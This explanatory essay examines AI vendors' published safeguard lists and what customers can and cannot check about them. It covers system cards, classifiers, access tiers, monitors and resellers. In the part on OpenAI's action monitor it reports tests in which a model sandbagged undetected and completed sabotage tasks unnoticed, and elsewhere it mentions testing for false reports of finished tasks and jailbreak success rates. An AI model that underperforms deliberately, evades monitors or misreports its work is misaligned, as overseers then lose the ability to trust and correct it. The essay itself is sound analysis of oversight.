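# Published lists of mitigations by AI vendors and whether customers can check them

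## What is a published list of mitigations, and what would it mean to check one?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and sell access to them through chat apps and through programming interfaces (APIs) that other companies build on. They also publish documents describing what they do to stop people from misusing the models, and to stop the models from doing harm that nobody asked for. These documents list mitigations, which are measures the vendor says it takes to lower risks from its models. Vendors often call them "safeguards". Typical mitigations include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type and what the model writes back, reviewing stored conversations, banning accounts, and limiting some capabilities to customers the vendor has vetted.

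The vendor writes the list and also runs the product. A paying customer sees the text that goes in and the text that comes out, but little of what happens in between. So it isn't obvious what would count as checking whether the list is true, partly because "true" covers several separate questions. Separating them takes some background on how these products fit together.

### The model and the system around it

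What people call "an AI" is usually a model plus a lot of other software. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. The system is the whole car, which includes the model, the app or API, the filters, the logs, the account database and the rules about who may log in. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, written for a model released in March 2023, counts use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system.

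The distinction starts to matter when the documents contain numbers. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's current flagship model, OpenAI ran several of the main safety tests with the production filters off. This was reasonable, because it wanted the model's own behaviour to meet the bar without help from other safeguards, but customers only ever use the model together with the parts around it. Those parts also differ somewhat between ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, all of which offer Astra. A customer's *deployed configuration* is the combination of model version, filters, thresholds, monitoring and access rights that applies to that customer's requests.

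### Where a mitigation can sit

The earliest mitigation is filtering the training data, from which developers can remove, say, detailed weapons literature. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes two limits of filtering. Much dangerous knowledge is also useful (vaccine research needs pathogen biology), and a model may piece together what was removed from the harmless material that remains. So developers rely more on later mitigations.

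The next mitigation is refusal training. Human raters score the model's answers, and developers train the model further to give the kind of answer that scores well, which for some requests is a refusal. Developers also write attacks on their own model and train it to resist them. Any effect of this training is in the model's weights, so it is present on every surface, meaning every route by which customers reach the model.

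A classifier is a separate program that reads the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity, and flags or blocks some of them. Because it isn't part of the model, the vendor has to connect it on each surface where the model is offered. The vendor can also set its threshold higher or lower.

Account-level controls act on the customer instead of the message. If an account keeps triggering the filters, the vendor can move it to a stricter setting, remove a capability or ban it. Some of the evidence for these decisions comes from offline monitoring, the review of stored traffic after the answers have been sent. Offline monitoring is too late to block an answer, but it can detect a harmful project that someone has split into innocent-looking steps across many sessions, a tactic that OpenAI includes in its threat model for cyberattacks.

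Vendors can also set access tiers, loosening or tightening the mitigations on the same model for different classes of customer. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks asking for a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration that an attacker could use a software flaw) under standard access, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders.

The last layer protects the model's weights through encryption, access controls and limits on outbound network traffic. Customers never notice it, but the other layers depend on it, because a thief with the weights can run the model without the safeguards around it and can also retrain it. Retraining may need only a few examples. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to an international review of the science, cites work on openly downloadable models in which fine-tuning (a short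 round of extra training) on fewer than 100 examples undid attempts to make a model unlearn harmful material.

Vendors stack these layers because each one sometimes fails, a strategy called defence in depth. For models released up to July 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that attackers given ten tries succeeded with a prompt injection (an input with instructions designed to get round the mitigations) about half of the time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still described attackers' success rate as high. OpenAI reports a much better figure for Astra, which resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own tests, but that is an average over single queries, not a result after ten tries.

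Layered mitigations can substitute for one another. Frontier Model Forum points out, for example, that a model with stronger behavioural training might need fewer access restrictions. A customer therefore can't learn much by counting the entries on a list.

### The documents

Lists of mitigations turn up in at least six kinds of document.

- A system card comes out with a particular model and reports the vendor's tests, the risks it found and the mitigations it applied.
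- A safety framework is a standing policy that fixes in advance which capabilities trigger which mitigations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies.
- A summary of a safeguards report is the public version of an internal file on whether the mitigations are good enough for launch. OpenAI prints its summary for Astra inside the system card.
- A legally required transparency report is a disclosure that a statute obliges the vendor to make.
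- Product documentation is for the people who build on the service or administer it, and covers settings, intended uses and known limits. Microsoft's Transparency Notes for its Copilot products are an example.
- A trust-centre page is where corporate buyers go for security certificates, audit papers and privacy terms.

The main difference between frameworks and cards is that a framework sets out what the vendor promises to do, while a card describes what it did. A framework covers what the vendor will do if a model turns out to be capable of, for example, substantial help with a biological weapon, and it may commit the vendor to hold back deployment until the mitigations are ready. Cards also go out of date. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, OpenAI opened a web page of running test results because system cards give safety figures only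 as they stood at launch.

All of these documents are incomplete on purpose. OpenAI calls its account of Astra's mitigations a "public summary" and holds back details that attackers could use. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) also warns that too much information would let malicious actors reverse-engineer the system. This is a fair reason, but it means that customers start from a partial list even when the vendor is honest.

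The system card grew out of the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one or two pages to go with any released model. It would give the model's intended uses and break down test results by groups such as race and gender; the worked examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. The outline of the format in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) mentions mitigations only as part of one item under "Ethical Considerations". In February 2022, researchers at Meta (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*) proposed system cards because products combine many components and a card for one model can't describe the whole. Meta's pilot covered the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. OpenAI adopted the name for generative models and credited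 both earlier formats in its GPT-4 card. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, listed mitigations outside the model, such as classifiers on users' prompts. Ordinary model cards mostly didn't add this kind of information. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, examined ten of them, all from outside the frontier vendors' flagship products, and found none that explained security measures against outside threats and only one that explained safety measures against harm.

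System cards inherited one weakness from model cards. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) recounts that Mitchell and colleagues had acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it, which is why there is interest in checking what cards say.

### Three things that "checking" can mean

Suppose that a vendor's list includes a classifier on biology questions. A customer who wants to check that entry might be asking any of the following:

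1. Does the classifier exist? (Has the vendor built it, and does it run anywhere?)
2. Is it on for this customer?
3. Does it work? (Does it stop enough of what it should stop, without stopping too much else?)

Evidence about one of these is often not evidence about the next, as OpenAI's arrangement for Astra illustrates. OpenAI describes a two-stage filter that scans all conversations. A fast classifier picks out messages on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policy, then classifies each response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. The filter also restricts help with lab work that has both good and bad uses, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

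There is decent evidence that the safeguards exist. OpenAI describes the mechanism in some detail, and SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, had access to a configuration with the safeguards in place.

Whether the restriction applies depends on who is asking. Through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme, vetted life-science organisations get a more permissive configuration, though monitoring continues and the most dangerous categories stay blocked. OpenAI has also trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on in high-risk cases. Two customers could therefore ask the same question about growing a virus and get opposite results, and the published description would be accurate for both.

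The hardest question is whether a mitigation works. In SecureBio's test, the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%.

Whether 82.9% is good depends on how one thinks the harm would come about. OpenAI believes an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so one answer getting through matters little, and that refusals, blocks and bans together add enough friction. At SecureBio's rate, five requests in a row would all get through about once in 7,000 tries if each were independent. They surely aren't, since an attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again. SecureBio had also cautioned, in its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, that the answers that get through vary a lot in risk.

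The 82.9% is a score for the whole configuration, including the model's own refusals, the classifier, and answers that a panel of models judged too empty to help. It doesn't show how much the classifier contributed, which could be most of the effect or hardly any. Similarly, a customer who sees a refusal may not be able to tell whether a classifier caused it, because the model's training can also produce refusals on a surface where no biology classifier is running.

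### Who is doing the checking

A consumer using a chat app has the least information, because they see only the public documents, the model's answers and refusals, and an occasional notice. Astra has a second kind of monitor, which checks whether the model is acting outside the user's instructions, for instance by deleting files without being asked. When that monitor pauses a conversation, OpenAI lets users of some products read an explanation and decide whether to resume.

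An API developer can test far more, by sending thousands of prompts and logging every reply. The developer also chooses the interface, which affects which mitigations are active. OpenAI applies the monitor for unwanted actions to Astra in its Responses API but not in its Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Developers whose applications serve many people can attach a safety identifier to the traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one end user instead of the whole application. They can then see where account-level enforcement applies, but not the thresholds for it.

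Enterprise buyers can question the vendor and negotiate a contract before signing. They can also have OpenAI automatically alert their security team when the monitor finds something. Such an alert is unusually direct evidence that a mitigation is running on the customer's own traffic. A lack of alerts is much weaker evidence, because there may have been nothing to find or the monitor may have missed something. OpenAI also can't always explain in detail why it paused or ended a conversation, because it honors its commitments not to retain some customers' data.

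A buyer who goes through a cloud reseller has to deal with two companies. OpenAI offers Astra directly, on Microsoft Azure and on AWS Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for models. Resellers publish their own documents, but these may cover other products. For example, the first three AI Service Cards from AWS, published in 2022, covered Amazon's own services for matching faces, reading identity documents and transcribing speech. OpenAI says the monitor for unwanted actions covers Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API. A customer who uses Astra through Amazon or Microsoft has to work out whether the monitor also covers that access, and which company to ask.

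## What do the vendors' lists say, and what do they leave out?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has a chapter on "safeguards" that describes the company's mitigations layer by layer. It is a good example partly because the model needs serious mitigations. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short companion to the card, explains that this means Astra can, given suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage.

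The chapter is the public version of an internal Safeguards Report, without details that could help attackers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group drew on the internal report to make its recommendation about the launch, and the company's leaders drew on it to decide that the mitigations were sufficient. Customers therefore get the list of mitigations and part of the argument that they are sufficient.

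### The Astra chapter, entry by entry

OpenAI begins with the threats, and discloses more about some than others. For cybersecurity it names three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For biology it discloses only that it has worked out three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and a different kind of attacker, and that it tests its mitigations against them. It showed the details to a few trusted outsiders and considers them too hazardous to publish. Withholding them seems reasonable, but it means other outsiders can't tell whether the scenarios include the one they worry about.

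Vendors give the most figures for refusal training. In OpenAI's tests, safe handling of the most dangerous biology prompts rose from 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.998 for Astra, while proper handling of harmless ones fell from 0.989 to 0.978. OpenAI also discloses that the biology prompts came from synthetic data, red-teaming and production traffic, and that the scores are for the model alone. The cybersecurity score is harder to apply because it is an equally weighted average over eight sources of test material. Three are production chats and five are simulated settings in which the model acts as an agent, so a company that uses only the chat app might care about only the first three.

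OpenAI trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the layers, so that an input that fools one layer is less likely to fool the next. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks, 0.25% of attacks get past both when their failures are independent, but 5% do when the same attacks fool both layers. The chapter contains no measurement of how much the failures overlap.

The misuse filter combines a fast topic classifier and a slower reasoning model with *activation classifiers*, which OpenAI first used with GPT-5.6. These classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network, while it writes an answer. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or continues. OpenAI describes this mechanism precisely but says only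 that it runs in "higher risk use cases", which the chapter doesn't define.

OpenAI reports end-to-end results for the filter on a deliberately difficult test set. The set mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the filter to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that hasn't appeared in production. Subject experts checked the examples. Scores on a set like this are useful for comparing two versions of a filter, but they don't measure how often the filter errs on ordinary traffic.

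OpenAI describes its monitor for unwanted actions by the model itself at length but gives no detection rate. The monitor reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before it answers or acts), and it runs alongside the work instead of holding each action for approval. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss things and that harm can happen before it intervenes. According to the overview, OpenAI also considers Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In adversarial tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The entry for the monitor omits these findings, which are the best available evidence about its weak spot. OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

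The two documents also differ on coverage. In the overview, OpenAI says it has added the monitor to "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. The card makes an exception for the Chat Completions API, where Astra can't combine reasoning with tools, but the exception doesn't make clear whether Astra can use tools there without reasoning. If it can, the overview overstates the monitor's coverage.

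OpenAI is fairly candid about attempts to break its mitigations. It thinks universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one) probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them expensive to find. One measured part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the attacked model's computation. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations in response.

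Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system, with feedback on which stage had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria determine how reassuring this is. An attack had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model competent at the task, which is sensible, because a jailbroken model that writes broken exploits is less dangerous. But the chapter gives no cut-off for either part, and it doesn't name the four organisations.

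OpenAI's description of account enforcement is vaguer. It lists the possible consequences, up to a ban, but describes the triggers as "defined" risk thresholds that vary by product and will change over time. OpenAI concedes that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work, but the chapter doesn't give the number of affected accounts, estimate how many belonged to innocent users, or mention an appeal.

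OpenAI does give figures for its access tiers. Besides the jump in exploit-writing under Daybreak Blue, it reports that even these vetted defenders get full help with only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, so a buyer can see roughly where the looser tier's limits are. Individual members who don't turn on extra account security drop back to standard access. OpenAI is also restricting "high-risk entities" and "high-risk jurisdictions", but doesn't name any of them.

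The last entry, on security, has two paragraphs about access controls, network isolation and detecting attempts to steal the weights, but no test results. The chapter has no entry on filtering training data.

OpenAI gives many figures for mitigations it can test by running a batch of prompts and scoring the replies, but none for those that rely on people and procedures, such as deciding whom to ban or keeping thieves out. Customers are also least able to test these mitigations themselves.

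### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, opens with an executive summary that describes the mitigations mostly by comparing them with those on other models. In biology, Opus 5.5 has the same "expanded biological safeguards" as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, its mitigations enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5 and are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. A reader who starts with the summary therefore needs to know what the safeguards on those three models block.

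Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives some of this detail. The two are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter mitigations for general use and Mythos 5.1 has looser ones for vetted customers. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for anyone, but its classifiers block riskier dual-use work. Anthropic admits that the classifiers also block some harmless requests, because it has chosen a wider safety margin while it improves them.

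Opus 5.5 also has a "temporarily wider" margin, and the summary doesn't include its size or end date. The margin matters more for this model than it might for another, because the classifiers have to block more when the model itself refuses less. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional production mitigations, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated and was the most helpful with legitimate security work.

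Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) also reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and runs verification programmes for security professionals and life scientists. It reports a new classifier, too, which screens a coding agent's actions before they run. As described, the classifier could stop the first harmful action, which OpenAI's monitor may be too late to do, but the article gives no figures for how often it succeeds. Near the top of its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says only that the model comes with "the safeguards we've developed for our most capable models".

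Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, by the blogger thezvi's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*. According to its contents list, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about five pages to a chapter on mitigations, with sections on training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, account enforcement, "AI control" and trusted access. A later section of about eight pages covers tests of the misuse mitigations for coverage and resistance to attack. Most of the rest concerns what the model can do and how it behaves.

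Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report on the model's general release, describes three real-time layers against jailbreaks. One analyses the request and the conversation around it, another uses internal components to detect dangerous inputs that look innocent, and a third monitors the model's reasoning and cuts off conversations that become harmful. In Google's tests, Argon followed hidden instructions planted in web pages, code or emails 0.7% of the time. Google also has a monitor that reads an agent's actions and chain of thought to block violations early. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) adds that vetted defenders in Google's Fairwind Program get a version without the cyber guardrails.

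A long report can still tell a reader little. thezvi complains that the report gives scores with no way to tell what they mean, and that its comparisons switch between two older Gemini models so that Argon always wins. The model card says the red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds". This tells a customer that Google had thresholds and Argon met them, which could be true at almost any level of robustness.

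The table below compares the layers. Each mark applies only to the material named in its column heading, and "named only" includes layers that a vendor describes at length but does not measure. OpenAI appears twice because its full chapter and its short overview give quite different impressions of the same product.

| Layer | OpenAI: Astra safeguards chapter | OpenAI: Astra overview | Anthropic: Opus 5.5 executive summary and launch coverage | Google: Argon report headings and launch coverage |
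|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and resistance to attack | described with figures | named only | named only | described with figures |
| Classifiers against misuse | described with figures | not mentioned | named only | named only |
| Monitoring of the model's own actions | named only | named only | named only | named only |
| Account enforcement | named only | named only | not mentioned | named only |
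| Access tiers | described with figures | not mentioned | named only | named only |
| Protection of the weights | named only | named only | not mentioned | not mentioned |

The table compares one vendor's full chapter with other vendors' summaries, so it should not be read as a ranking. The fairest comparison is between the two OpenAI columns. A buyer who read only the overview would not learn that Astra has a misuse filter or a looser tier for vetted defenders. An item marked "Not mentioned" may also appear in another document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate document from August, has a heading for the security of model weights. It also has a section on the scope of its redactions, so this list, too, has a fuller private version.

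### Missing cards and thin ones

Some products have no card. xAI released Grok 4, its flagship at the time, in July 2025 without one, and published a card the following month. A gap remained in 2026 for its image generator, Grok Imagine, according to an audit by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

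The audit covered 14 image and video generators chosen from popular leaderboards. Kale and colleagues looked for a public model card or system card for each, and then for any reported evaluation concerning children, explicit sexual content or CSAM. Nine products had a card, but Runway Gen 4.5, Midjourney, Pika, Luma and Grok Imagine did not. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported evaluations on all three subjects. The DALL·E 3 card reported evaluation of explicit content only, and the other six cards, including those for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, reported none on any of the three.

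Kale and colleagues warn that missing documentation doesn't show that the mitigations are missing, and they didn't test the products. They also suggest a legal reason why vendors may publish little about CSAM testing. Deliberately generating CSAM is illegal in the United States even as a test, so developers report that they either test stand-in concepts or avoid such testing. A blank may therefore mean that the vendor did nothing, did something but didn't publish it, or couldn't lawfully run the obvious test. Publishing this information also has a drawback, because offenders can use it to find poorly protected models just as responsible buyers can use it to find well-protected ones.

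Much of the grid is empty for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't see traffic or ban accounts once the weights are on someone else's computer. The developer can still use training, documentation and licence terms. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the Hugging Face repository as of 11 January 2026. They searched each model card for safety keywords based on a risk taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, and recorded whether it had a licence and an acceptable use policy, which states what users may not do with the model.

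Nearly all the models (498) had a card, and 376 had fields specific to safety, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. A card's contents depended mainly on who wrote it. Cards from Meta and Google had more safety keywords, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had fewer. When Chae and colleagues mapped the cards by the similarity of their text, several developers' cards formed their own clusters. Download counts accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card had, so customer demand doesn't seem to be improving documentation.

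A keyword count is a crude measure, since a card can mention biological weapons without describing any mitigation. The content of the safety sections was more informative. Many contained what Chae and colleagues call non-operational claims, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without giving the test procedure, the failures observed, or the kinds of attack under which safety degrades. Nobody can reproduce such a claim or prove it wrong.

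Two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, can carry different prohibitions. Its main models come with its own licence, which has use restrictions attached. Its distilled models, smaller ones trained to imitate a larger model, come under the permissive MIT licence together with the terms of whatever base model DeepSeek started from. Chae and colleagues also doubt that use policies bind anyone when they accompany a permissive licence that grants broad rights without conditions.

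### What is commonly absent

Even the detailed lists rarely give thresholds. OpenAI calls the thresholds of its action monitor "conservative" and Anthropic calls its safety margin "wider", but a customer can't learn from either word how suspicious a request has to look before the vendor acts on it. The security argument for withholding thresholds is strong, because an abuser who knew how many flagged requests lead to an account review could stop just short of that number and open a new account.

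The same argument is much weaker for error rates in production, which reveal little about how to get past a filter. They matter because test results don't carry over to real traffic, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt at a biological weapon, and that a filter catches every such attempt while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless conversations. It would flag about 100 harmless conversations for each real attempt. A vendor could report excellent results on a balanced test set and still run a filter whose flags are nearly all mistakes.

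Relative figures don't show how often a model's classifiers trigger. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, that model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's. That could mean a fall from 10% of conversations to 1.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.015%. A security firm deciding whether the model is usable would want to know the actual rate.

Vendors give incomplete information about which product surfaces their mitigations cover. OpenAI specifies where its action monitor runs, which suggests that publishing such information is safe enough, but it says only that enforcement thresholds "vary by product surface". Differences between models can be just as easy to miss. OpenAI later added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card, and gave them the mitigations described in the card for GPT-5.6. A customer who switches from Astra to GPT-6 Sol to save money therefore gets a different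 list of mitigations, even though both models are in the same document.

Dates of change are the easiest omission to fix. OpenAI's card has notes dated 22 September 2026 for corrected health scores and updated alignment tests, but its safeguards chapter has no comparable history of when a filter or threshold changed. Anthropic has done more at least once. The changelog in its earlier system card, *claude fable 5*, records a revised description of the mitigation for requests about developing frontier language models, which now sends them to an Opus model. A customer who had saved the original card would have had an outdated account of what the product did. One entry for Opus 5.5 includes a start date. Help Net Security reports that "preserved thinking", which stops API users from editing the model's earlier context and so makes the model harder to copy, applies to accounts created on or after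 31 August 2026, so customers with older accounts can tell that it doesn't apply to them.

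## How can the system a customer uses differ from the one the list describes?

The mitigations a customer gets can differ from the published list depending on the product, the access tier, the reseller, the account's history and the date the account was opened. Some published results also come from a configuration that most customers can't get. Vendors document many of these differences, but often on a help page or in a short note rather than in the list entry they affect.

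### Tests of a different configuration

With the production filters off, Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's fixed test set, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers get the filters as well, so their system should be at least this hard to break with the same prompts.

Other omissions make a result fit some customers better than others. OpenAI tested for deception, such as falsely reporting that a coding task is finished, without the instructions it adds in all its own products to discourage this behaviour. ChatGPT users get those instructions, but developers on the API write their own, so the published rates probably fit developers' systems better. Anthropic saw a similar effect with Mythos 5.1, which handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt (the standing instructions given before a user's message) includes safety instructions.

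OpenAI's agents come with a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. A developer who builds an agent on the same model without a similar policy loses that mitigation. OpenAI measured the policy's effect in adversarial workplace tests. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome 18.8% of the time without the policy and 8.0% with it, a reduction of more than half. For Astra the overall difference was small, 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it.

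When a vendor publishes capability results, the customer may get a much less capable system than the one tested. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI posted two days before the release, reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The results shown are for Daybreak Blue access, not the default configuration, as the post discloses in a one-line note. Astra completes few exploit-writing tasks on standard access, so a buyer who missed the note would badly overestimate what they were getting.

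Anthropic makes this difference clearer. It tested Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off, and the model built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against part of the Firefox browser. Anthropic says it left Fable 5.1 out of the cybersecurity results because Fable's classifiers fired consistently across all the capability evaluations, and the flagged requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that a Fable customer gets almost exactly Opus 4.8's performance on cyber tasks.

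### The same model in different products

When OpenAI's monitor for unwanted actions pauses a task, what happens next depends on the product. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. In other products, such as the API, the task stops.

This matters because OpenAI expects false alarms, and warns that the system may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks that don't look related to cybersecurity. An engineer watching Codex can clear a false alarm in a minute, but an API job running overnight may stay stopped until someone notices. OpenAI says some conversations can't be resumed at all.

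The card also describes an exception that the post leaves out. Some requests to the Responses API are stateless, meaning they carry no lasting identifier that ties them to a conversation. These requests use neither a persistent chain of thought nor WebSockets, a type of connection that stays open between messages. The monitor still checks them and can alert the customer's security team, but it can't join them into a complete record of the task or pause the conversation automatically. The task therefore continues, and the alert is useful only if somebody has set it up and is reading it.

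OpenAI has published one direct comparison of its misuse filters across products. On 29 September it launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and can work across email, text messages and Slack. It tested dots and Codex on the same set of cybersecurity requests. The filters blocked 92% of exploit-development and red-teaming requests in both products, and they blocked 87.5% of high-risk requests in dots and 85% in Codex. This is decent evidence that the filters carried over to dots. However, the model's instructions differ between the two products. Dots have their own confirmation policy, and their software gives it higher priority than Codex gives its policy.

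### Access tiers and individual accounts

Two customers who both use GPT-6 Astra can have very different tools, because OpenAI's Daybreak programme changes what the model will do without changing its name. Besides the jump in exploit-writing, completion of cyber red-teaming tasks rises from 7.4% under standard access to 76.9% under Daybreak Blue. The gap may narrow, since OpenAI expected the mitigations at launch to cause more friction than it ultimately intends.

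Anthropic gives its tiers separate names, so a customer can at least tell from the name whether they have the stricter or the looser version. It used separate names in June 2026 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and again for the 5.1 versions.

Customers still can't tell from the name which mitigations are on. In its summary of the 5.1 card, Anthropic says Mythos has "more permissive safeguards", but a later passage on testing says it has "no safeguards". The later phrase may be shorthand for the configuration that Anthropic tested. The access programmes suggest that a vetted customer gets looser biology mitigations through one programme and will soon be able to get looser cybersecurity mitigations through another. A laboratory with Mythos access for biology might therefore not have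 the version that produced the published exploit results.

Claude Enterprise customers without direct access to Mythos can also use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Enterprise customer. A company could therefore be on the strict tier when its staff ask Claude about a vulnerability and use the looser model only for the scanner's work.

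Customers on the same tier can also get different systems. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it applies a stricter refusal boundary, which rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that the standard policy allows. It has also widened the context that its monitors consider for these users. In its description of account enforcement, OpenAI doesn't commit to telling the customer about the stricter boundary. It does say that it may prompt some users to apply for trusted access, which would be a strong hint. Without that prompt, the customer may conclude that the model has got worse, or that everyone gets the same refusals.

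Astra also applies stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and self-harm for users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, and it is supposed to avoid romantic roleplay with them. Predictions are sometimes wrong, so presumably some adults and teenagers get the configuration meant for the other group. OpenAI ran its tests for under-18s with these protections in place, so the scores don't apply to a teenager whom the system takes for an adult.

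### Resellers and data retention

Some mitigations still apply when a customer uses a model through a reseller. AWS documents a refusal from Fable 5 on Bedrock, with an explanation that refers to restrictions on cyber content and Anthropic's Usage Policy. Customers can therefore be fairly confident that the cyber classifier is present on Bedrock.

The features around the classifier are less uniform. Anthropic can automatically retry a flagged request on another model, and it offers this feature in beta on its own API and on the version of Claude that it manages on Google Cloud. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* does not list Bedrock or the version that Google manages on Google Cloud among the places where the automatic retry works. Customers there have to set up the retry in their own software. What happens after a refusal on Google Cloud therefore depends on which version the customer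 uses.

Resellers can attach conditions too. According to aiapiradar, an unofficial guide for developers, Bedrock customers who wanted Fable 5 in June had to opt in to sharing data with the model's provider, and customers of Google's Vertex AI had to sign a safety addendum. Those terms may have changed. A buyer should also ask whether the reseller runs its own content filters, what their default settings are, and who can change them. The buyer can't learn this from the model developer's system card, because the reseller controls those settings.

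Offline monitoring reviews stored traffic, so it depends on what data the customer shares with the vendor. Some business customers buy zero data retention, an agreement that the vendor won't keep their prompts or the model's answers. The vendor should then have less to review later, though real-time filters can still run because they act before anything needs to be stored.

Vendors seem to handle this conflict differently for different models. longform.social, another unofficial source, reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* confirms that Opus 5 is compatible with zero data retention. If both are right, a customer whose contracts forbid retention can use Opus 5 but not Fable 5, and Anthropic has kept fuller records for the more capable models.

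OpenAI's card doesn't explain how much of its account-level review still works for customers with zero data retention. I expect zero retention to meaningfully weaken the review, but how much depends on which flags and summaries the contract lets OpenAI keep.

### When another model answers

One of Anthropic's mitigations changes which model the customer is using. When Fable 5 gets certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or model distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs), it can redirect them to the less capable Opus 4.8. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes the same fallback "on most interfaces", and Anthropic's product documentation shows which interfaces that includes.

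In Anthropic's own apps, automatic switching is on by default. Constellation Research quotes the company's explanation from June that the app reruns the blocked request on Opus 4.8, shows a notice, and labels the response with the model that answered. According to Anthropic's help page, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so a harmless follow-up question also goes to the weaker model. Switching back may not last, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifiers again.

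Users of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged message pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

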